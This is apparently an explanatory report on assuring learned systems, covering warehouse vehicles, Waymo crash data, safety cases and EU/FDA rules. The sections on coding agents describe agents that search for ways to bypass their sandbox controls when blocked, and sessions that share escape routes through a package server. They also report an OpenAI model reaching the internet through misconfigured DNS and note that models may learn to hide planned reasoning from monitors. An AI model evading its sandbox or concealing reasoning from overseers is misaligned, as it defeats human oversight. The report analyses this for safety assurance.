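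Importance sampling makes the dangerous condition common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Each simulated collision counts in proportion to how much rarer its conditions are in reality:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, $f$ is the real probability of the run's conditions, and $g$ is their probability in the simulator. If a person steps out in half of 10,000 runs, about 100 of those runs end in a collision. Each collision has a weight $f/g$ of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or two per million, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain random sampling would need about 50 million runs for the same precision.

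The saving depends on choosing the right danger. If the vehicle also hits a shelf in a single run with nobody present, that collision has a weight of about 2 and makes the estimate 100 times larger. The simulator also cannot supply the figure of one in 10,000. If people actually step out ten times as often, the true rate is ten times the estimate.

The 2% may be wrong too, because real floors are dustier than simulated ones and real scanner readings are worse. Engineers can repeat some of the scenarios on a test track with a dummy. If the vehicle hits the dummy in 5 of 100 track runs, the 95% interval for the risk runs from about 1.6% to 11%. That range includes the simulator's 2%, but also risks more than five times higher, so agreement between simulator and track is weak support unless there are many track runs.

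Showing that a system is unsafe takes far less testing than showing that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. No plausible difference between the simulator and reality would turn these results into a pass. The tests also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios.

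### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The public was already exposed to the cars during those miles, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what companies could show before release.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets, weighted towards the districts where the taxis drive most. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault. Its published reductions imply the counts below. The intervals are approximate and are calculated from those counts, treating the human benchmark as exact.

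| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The first row depends partly on a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

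*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded IIHS, also found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers had to judge which incidents met that standard, and only 64 driverless Waymo crashes did.

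IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system, which does not require companies to disclose mileage. Only Waymo discloses it, so nobody can calculate crash rates for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers, but this cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so Waymo's results may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's figures by crash type count against that explanation. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, where emergency braking helps most. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars also had 90%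 fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Nobody knows how many miles are driven by people who are always sober and attentive, so Waymo's cars can't yet be compared with those drivers.

Infobae also reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. A taxi that blocks a fire engine would not appear in the table unless something hit it.

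The evidence is strong for injuries of any severity and for airbag deployments, on the roads that Waymo used. It is weaker for serious injuries because there were only three such crashes, and weaker still for single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where it had no serious-injury crash in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. In Los Angeles, the upper limit from 67 million miles is 0.045, below the benchmark of 0.15, so the data do support a reduction there.

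The data can't show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Tucson.com's *Data* describes one fatal crash in federal records, from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. Counting that death raises the upper confidence limit on the death rate over 271.3 million miles to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above RAND's national figure of 1.09. The national figure includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

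The totals also do not describe one system, because Waymo combines all its software versions. The record is good evidence about Waymo's process for developing and approving releases, but it cannot show that the next release is safe. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

### Agents that search for a way through

Random sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often pedestrians cause problems for a vehicle, because they don't study its weaknesses before stepping into the road. A capable software agent, however, may search for unusual routes to its goal, and how hard it searches depends on what blocks it.

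Suppose the coding agent has no permitted way to finish one task in 1,000, and that it tries to bypass its controls in half of those cases. That happens in one session in 2,000, so there is a 22% chance that 3,000 ordinary test sessions contain no example. If the company later assigns harder tasks, and one in ten can't be finished in a permitted way, the rate rises to one session in 20 even though the model and the sandbox haven't changed.

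Testers can apply the idea behind importance sampling by creating dead ends deliberately. Two hundred dead ends would produce about 100 attempts to get out, and testers could weight the result by how often dead ends occur in real work. But they can't weight a route that nobody has imagined. Testers can use random sessions to estimate how often the agent tries to get out, but they need escape tests like those for the sandbox to find out whether it could succeed.

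Test sessions may also not be independent. If 3,000 sessions can exchange messages through a package server, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, they may amount to little more than one long trial, because a route found in one session becomes available to all the others. Engineers who find such a route should assume that the agent will use it until somebody closes it, rather than discount the risk because the agent is unlikely to discover it.

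## How is the evidence joined in a safety case, and what do regulators accept?

A company that wants to put the warehouse vehicle into service may have a proof about the monitor's code, a hazard rate from simulation, brake test results and an inspector's note about the barrier along the walkway. A safety case joins these in an argument that someone outside the project can check, because there is no formula for combining them.

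Bloomfield and Rushby divide a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "from 2 m/s, the vehicle always stops within 1.4 metres". Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment, such as fifty test stops. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough and how several smaller claims establish a larger one.

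The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. By the 3/n rule, fifty good stops are compatible with a failure rate as high as 6%. They support the claim only if there are also reasons to expect later stops to be similar, such as testing with the heaviest permitted load and a brake check before every shift.

A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false or why its evidence may not support it. "The tests used new brake pads" is a defeater for the claim about stopping. Engineers can remove it by testing worn pads, show that it makes no difference, or narrow the top claim to vehicles with pads above a certain thickness. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion. In practice, this demanding standard means searching for defeaters until the remaining ones are too far-fetched to matter.

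### A safety case for the warehouse vehicle

The top claim has to be about the whole vehicle. Suppose it reads: "In the marked aisles of this warehouse, on a dry, level floor, with the stated load and at up to 2 m/s, the vehicle hits a person at most twice in a million hours." The limit is illustrative, and the people who set it have to include more than the vehicle's designers. Five branches support the claim:

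| Branch | Claim | Main evidence | A defeater to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The network takes at most one hazardous action in 10,000 hours | Trials and simulation of this version, condition by condition | The trials included little glare |
| Monitor | It misses at most 1% of those actions | Traced code; staged hazards that resemble the network's own | Laser light passes through a glass panel |
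| Fallback | A stationary vehicle harms nobody | Inspection of every route | The vehicle stops across a fire exit |
| Actuators | The brake acts in time and delivers at least 2 m/s² | Full stop before each shift | There is oil elsewhere on the floor |
| Interaction | The other four claims stay true when the parts work together | Analysis of shared causes, timing and conflicts; trials of the complete vehicle | A hazard that no single part causes |

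The first two rows give one accident per million hours, half of the allowance. The other half has to cover brake faults and everything in the interaction branch.

Developers can choose how much a safety case depends on the network. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum, from cases that take no credit for the learned component to cases that take full credit for it. The case here takes some credit for the network. If a reviewer rejected the network's hazard rate and assumed one hazardous action a minute, a monitor that misses 1% of hazardous actions would allow an accident about every 100 minutes. A case that takes no credit for the network needs a gate that certifies sets of actions, or something equally strong.

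### Why interaction needs its own branch

The first four claims can all be true as written while the top claim is false. Suppose the brake engineers measured a deceleration of 2 m/s² with a 500-kilogram pallet, and the monitor's programmers used that figure. The loading crew then follows a newer rule that allows much heavier pallets. If the total weight doubles and the braking force stays the same, the vehicle slows at only 1 m/s². The monitor still reacts at 2.1 metres, and in the worst case the vehicle hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. The brake test and the monitor's code were both correct, but nobody had checked that the test load matched the load carried in the aisle.

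The interaction branch should therefore contain at least these claims:

- Each part guarantees what the next part assumes, including load, speed and delay.
- No single condition disables both the policy and its protection, or the monitor and the brake.
- When two controllers command the same actuator, a fixed rule decides which command wins.
- After a change to one part, somebody re-examines the claims about the others.

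The sudden turn towards a person beside the vehicle also belongs here, because the network, monitor and brake each worked as intended. Trials of the complete vehicle belong here too, because they test combinations that no component test covers.

Splitting the case into branches can produce a conclusion that a careful manager would reject, even if each branch looks solid. If engineers are 95% confident in each of the five claims, and the top claim needs all five, their confidence in it could be as low as 75%, because the 5% doubts may add up.

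### A sandbox branch for the coding agent

The coding agent's case has the same structure. The main claim in its sandbox branch is that no command changes anything outside the disposable copy or sends anything out of it. Three smaller claims support this. The first is that the access rules are right, which engineers show by listing permissions and trying forbidden actions. The second is that the sandbox enforces those rules against this model, which they show with escape tests or a proof about the kernel. The third is that the sandbox is running in every session, which the start-up check establishes.

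OpenAI's September 2026 incident is a real defeater for the claim about rules. Business Today reports that the model reached the live internet through misconfigured DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. A reviewer who read only the firewall's list of blocked connections could have accepted the claim of "no internet access" without noticing that name lookups left by another route. Monitoring caught the breach, but the automatic stop also failed, so two branches of the safety case would have failed in one incident.

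Help Net Security reports that OpenAI relies on monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce one another. A safety case could give each its own branch, but the safeguards can also interfere with one another. The Indian Express describes OpenAI's advice that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful to monitors. If graders punished suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to stop writing it down while still doing what it had planned. Its training scores would improve while the monitor's coverage fell. A safety case with separate branches for alignment and monitoring would show only the improvement, unless another branch covered how the two interact.

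### The argument for a neural flight controller

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applies part of an existing rulebook, the US military's airworthiness handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, to a learned controller. The controller is a neural network whose output passes through a control barrier function filter, and the network may keep learning in flight.

The handbook's criteria presuppose that engineers can verify the controller directly. Rowanhill and colleagues write the usual reasoning as

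$$C_v \land V_v \;\therefore\; V_p$$

where $C_v$ and $V_v$ are verified properties of the controller and the vehicle, and $V_p$ is the safety property they want, such as staying inside permitted airspace. With the filter it becomes

$$C'_v \land R_v \land V'_v \;\therefore\; V_p$$

Here $R_v$ stands for the filter's verified properties, and the primes mark sets of properties that should be easier to verify. In this argument, a monitor can reduce what engineers must show about a policy. The "therefore" is inductive, so the premises support the conclusion well but don't make it certain.

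They examined the relevant criteria in the handbook's sections 14 and 15, on system safety and software, and judged that the ordinary methods of compliance would not be practical for a complex network on two of them:

| Criterion | What it requires | What the filter argument achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3 | Evaluating software to eliminate its contribution to hazards | Partial compliance, limited to hazards that the filter's constraints rule out |
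| 15.2.3 | A plan for verifying all the system's functions | Compliance, with no stated limitation |

The second verdict seems generous. The filter argument shows that the control system performs one of its main functions, keeping the aircraft within its safety constraints. But the criterion covers every function, and the argument does not show that the network can follow a route or complete a mission. Ordinary testing could supply some of that evidence, but then the finding of no limitation would depend on the tests as well as the filter.

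The engineers' top claim is that the control system remains safe even when the network proposes an unsafe command. The claim depends on every command passing through the filter, and on the filter always finding a safe command in time. Each safety constraint also needs a correct barrier function, and a single command must be able to satisfy all the barrier functions at once.

The paper counts 51 pieces of required evidence, although its breakdown by type adds up to 55, including one goal left to whoever builds the system. The largest group is 11 proofs and mathematical analyses. Eight more items analyse requirements and assumptions, and another eight concern simulation inputs, so most of the work goes into showing that the models are right.

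The argument doesn't cover actuator failures such as a jammed control surface, because Rowanhill and colleagues define a safe control signal as one that satisfies the constraints if the vehicle carries it out correctly. They also ran out of time to analyse sections 4 and 6, which concern systems and control behaviour. Their design is abstract and not based on a particular aircraft, and they leave regulators and other experts to judge the quality of such arguments. The paper is good evidence that a filter can fit into an old rulebook, but it doesn't show that an airworthiness authority would approve an aircraft on that basis.

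### The York critique of frontier-AI safety cases

AI developers have also taken up the term. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as a complement to companies' safety frameworks, because a framework sets policy for an organisation while a safety case assesses one system. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that the developers' literature uses the name without enough of the method. This literature justifies safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but the York group points out that this justification fails if developers don't also adopt the techniques that produced the record.

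Their main complaint is that much of the literature starts too late, with the decision to release a finished model, and supports that decision by showing that the model doesn't do dangerous things in tests. In aircraft engineering, the safety argument starts with design decisions and continues until the aircraft leaves service. Engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they don't argue that an aircraft is safe because it didn't crash in trials. For a language model, the argument would include what went into the training data, whether training rewards deception, and what the developer does when monitoring after release reveals a problem.

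Feakins and colleagues also found a published case that supported the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument linking the two. The same gap exists between fifty test stops and a claim about every stop. Feakins and colleagues also object to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case" because it would split up steps that affect one another.

In their alternative, developers start with hazards. They remove the ones they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the others, and record what risk remains and who accepted it. Under a UK principle, risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, so a developer may stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

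This works for a brake but may not work for catastrophes. The York group notes that a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to carry infinite severity, and suggests the UK principle could ease this problem. But if the severity is infinite, no safety measure is too expensive, and the principle would never permit deployment. Somebody first has to put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum probability, because the principle doesn't provide either.

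The worked example is also weaker than the method it illustrates. It concerns a model that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so they train the model on human feedback and then add deliberative alignment, which teaches it to reason about safety rules before answering. Both measures change the same model, so one prompt may defeat both. The person responsible finally accepts a risk that the model has become more sycophantic, but the example leaves out how much risk of weapons assistance remains.

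The criticism about timing is still persuasive. But an aircraft designer knows why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, while an AI developer can document every training decision and still be unable to explain why the resulting model is honest. A record of a model's whole life is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same record for an engine, and developers will have to depend more on tests and containment than the York group's comparison suggests.

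Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks developers should focus on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases. The York researchers reply that a proper case gathers evidence throughout development, and that a document written afterwards to confirm a decision is "paper safety". Both sides worry that a company writing its own case has a motive to stop looking for defeaters. It therefore makes sense to pay someone else to find them.

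### OpenAI's "aspirational north star"

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases in steps. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) described one kind of report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed both, assessed the remaining risk and advised the leadership on deployment.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By 18 November, it was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

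In the September wording, OpenAI is still working towards safety cases and does not claim to have a complete argument behind each training run. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not internal or public deployment, which is where much of the literature criticised at York begins. OpenAI's safety reviews between stages could connect the arguments for training and deployment if each review carries forward the evidence and unresolved defeaters from the last one.

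Those reviews are largely internal. The Safety Advisory Group may take part, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports a broader proposal from December that every developer should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, with monitorability as the priority at the first. Someone would have to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could give the companies common criteria, but outsiders would have little reason to trust the verdicts of a body founded by developers unless it had independent reviewers.

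### Cases that update themselves

If the warehouse company retrains its network every month, a safety case on paper will soon no longer match the vehicle. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Xiaofei Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes software that regenerates the case whenever a component changes.

Each result becomes a record that lists the property tested, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the conditions. The record also includes a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact file tested. When developers change or combine components, rules calculate the new values, and an automatic check blocks any release that violates the safety policy. Developers need to recheck only the claims that depend on the changed component.

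Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%, and its owners add 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The software computes

$$\frac{0.95 \times 8000 + 0.80 \times 2000}{10000} = 0.92$$

and records 92% for the new collection without a manual review. After release, the chatbot's error rate climbs from 2% to 5%. Anything above the 3% limit alerts an engineer, and anything above 4% makes the software restore the previous version.

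The bookkeeping is useful because it shows which evidence still applies after a change. In the warehouse, a new network would have a new fingerprint, so the old hazard rate and coverage would lapse at once while the brake test stayed valid. The example's reasoning is less reliable. As with the warehouse camera, the 92% is an average over the wrong mix of conditions. It weights accuracy by the mix of documents rather than the mix of users' questions. If half of those questions concern the new documents, the relevant accuracy is 87.5%.

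Another rule assigns two voting models the robustness of the weaker one, so a pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.6. If a disagreement counts as a failure, the pair succeeds only when both models do, which can be anywhere from 40% to 60% of the time. The rule then gives the best case, although Zhao calls it conservative.

Restoring the previous chatbot may not help either. In Zhao's story, the errors probably rose because users had started asking about topics that the documents didn't cover, and nothing suggests that the older version handled those topics better. An automatic response, like a vehicle's fallback, needs an argument that it fixes the likely cause.

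Zhao acknowledges that the method works best for evidence that is certain and easy to quantify, and suggests adding reviews signed by human experts. The interaction branch needs such reviews most. Software can detect a change to the monitor's threshold, but a person has to notice that the loading rules and the brake test assume different pallets.

### What regulators examine

The rules that might apply to learned policies differ in what they assess and in how much they allow a monitor to do:

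| Rule or standard | Status | What it assesses | Can a monitor lower the demands on the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI rules (EU aviation) | Guidance from 2024; detailed specifications proposed in November 2025 | Both the learned component and the system | Partly; a conventional backup can cover risks that evidence about the model leaves open |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Joint standard in development | How developers build and verify the learned component for an aircraft system | Through the assurance level that the system design assigns |
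| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Published in December 2024; voluntary | Both | Yes, if it is sufficiently independent |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Third edition, 2023; voluntary | The whole system, through a safety case | Yes, if the safety case justifies it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | The machine, with extra scrutiny for learned safety functions | Yes, in effect |
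| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | The AI system; general-purpose models have separate duties | No stated reduction, but it may affect whether the duties apply |
| FDA change control plans (US medical devices) | Final guidance since December 2024 | The device, together with planned changes to its model | No general reduction |

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) find broad agreement in aviation that a learned component belongs behind an independently designed monitor, within hard limits and under human supervision. They work for a company that builds systems on this pattern, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also concede that the documents they cite, which include concept papers, roadmaps and the unfinished joint standard, do not form one certification regime.

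Existing practice for aircraft systems gives limited credit for a monitor. Under the guideline ARP4754B, if a catastrophic failure requires both the policy and an independent monitor to fail, developers can build the monitor to Level A and the policy to as low as Level C. Dmitriev and colleagues showed how a neural network can meet the software objectives, but only at Level D, so the policy is still one level short. For the next most severe class of failure, the monitor needs Level B and the policy can be built to Level D, which a network can reach. The gap for catastrophic failures is a large part of why aviation needs new rules for machine learning, although ASTM F3269-21 already offers a route for unmanned aircraft.

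Car makers have more freedom because ISO 26262 lets them split a safety requirement at the standard's strictest level, D, so that the monitor must meet all of it and the policy needs only ordinary quality management. The monitor and policy must be independent, so a camera-based monitor that fails in the same glare as the policy would not qualify. ISO/PAS 8800 extends that standard to cover errors caused by imperfect training.

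### The warehouse vehicle and the coding agent under EU law

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The warehouse vehicle's steering network has no safety function and its laser monitor is conventional, so neither would trigger this requirement, but a learned camera monitor could. The wording doesn't make clear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving, and a manufacturer would be wise to settle that before choosing the camera monitor.

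This gives designers a sensible reason to keep learning out of the monitor. However, "the steering network has no safety function" is true only if the network's worst turn can't hurt anyone, which requires the lower speed limit near people. The legal classification therefore depends on a claim in the interaction branch.

The AI Act makes a similar distinction. As adopted in 2024, it treats a component as a safety component if the component performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A reliable monitor could keep the steering network from meeting the second condition by preventing its failures from causing danger. For high-risk AI, the Act requires risk management, human oversight and robustness, which it says may be achieved through backup or fail-safe plans. It doesn't specify how far a good backup would reduce the evidence needed about the model. The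 duties start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Repairing tests in a company's own software is not among the listed uses. The developer of the model behind the coding agent may also have duties. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to OpenAI, the framework's risk processes apply to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around its oversight. None of this covers the gate, credentials and sandbox that a customer puts around the model. The customer has to write that part of the coding agent's safety case, and there may be no regulator to read it.

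### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has the most developed approach to retraining. When a manufacturer seeks authorisation for a medical device that uses AI, it can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be developed and tested, and how they will affect benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

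A plan of this kind would suit the warehouse vehicle. It could allow a new steering network every month if the network passes the condition-by-condition comparison with the old one and the complete vehicle passes its track trials. Otherwise, the old network stays. Zhao's software could enforce the comparison, and reviewers would mainly look for conditions missing from the list.

The plan would specify in advance what evidence each version of the network needs, and having a monitor would not lower that standard. The plan would cover only the changes listed in it, so a company that also wanted to replace the laser scanner or send the vehicle out into the yard would have to go back to the regulator.
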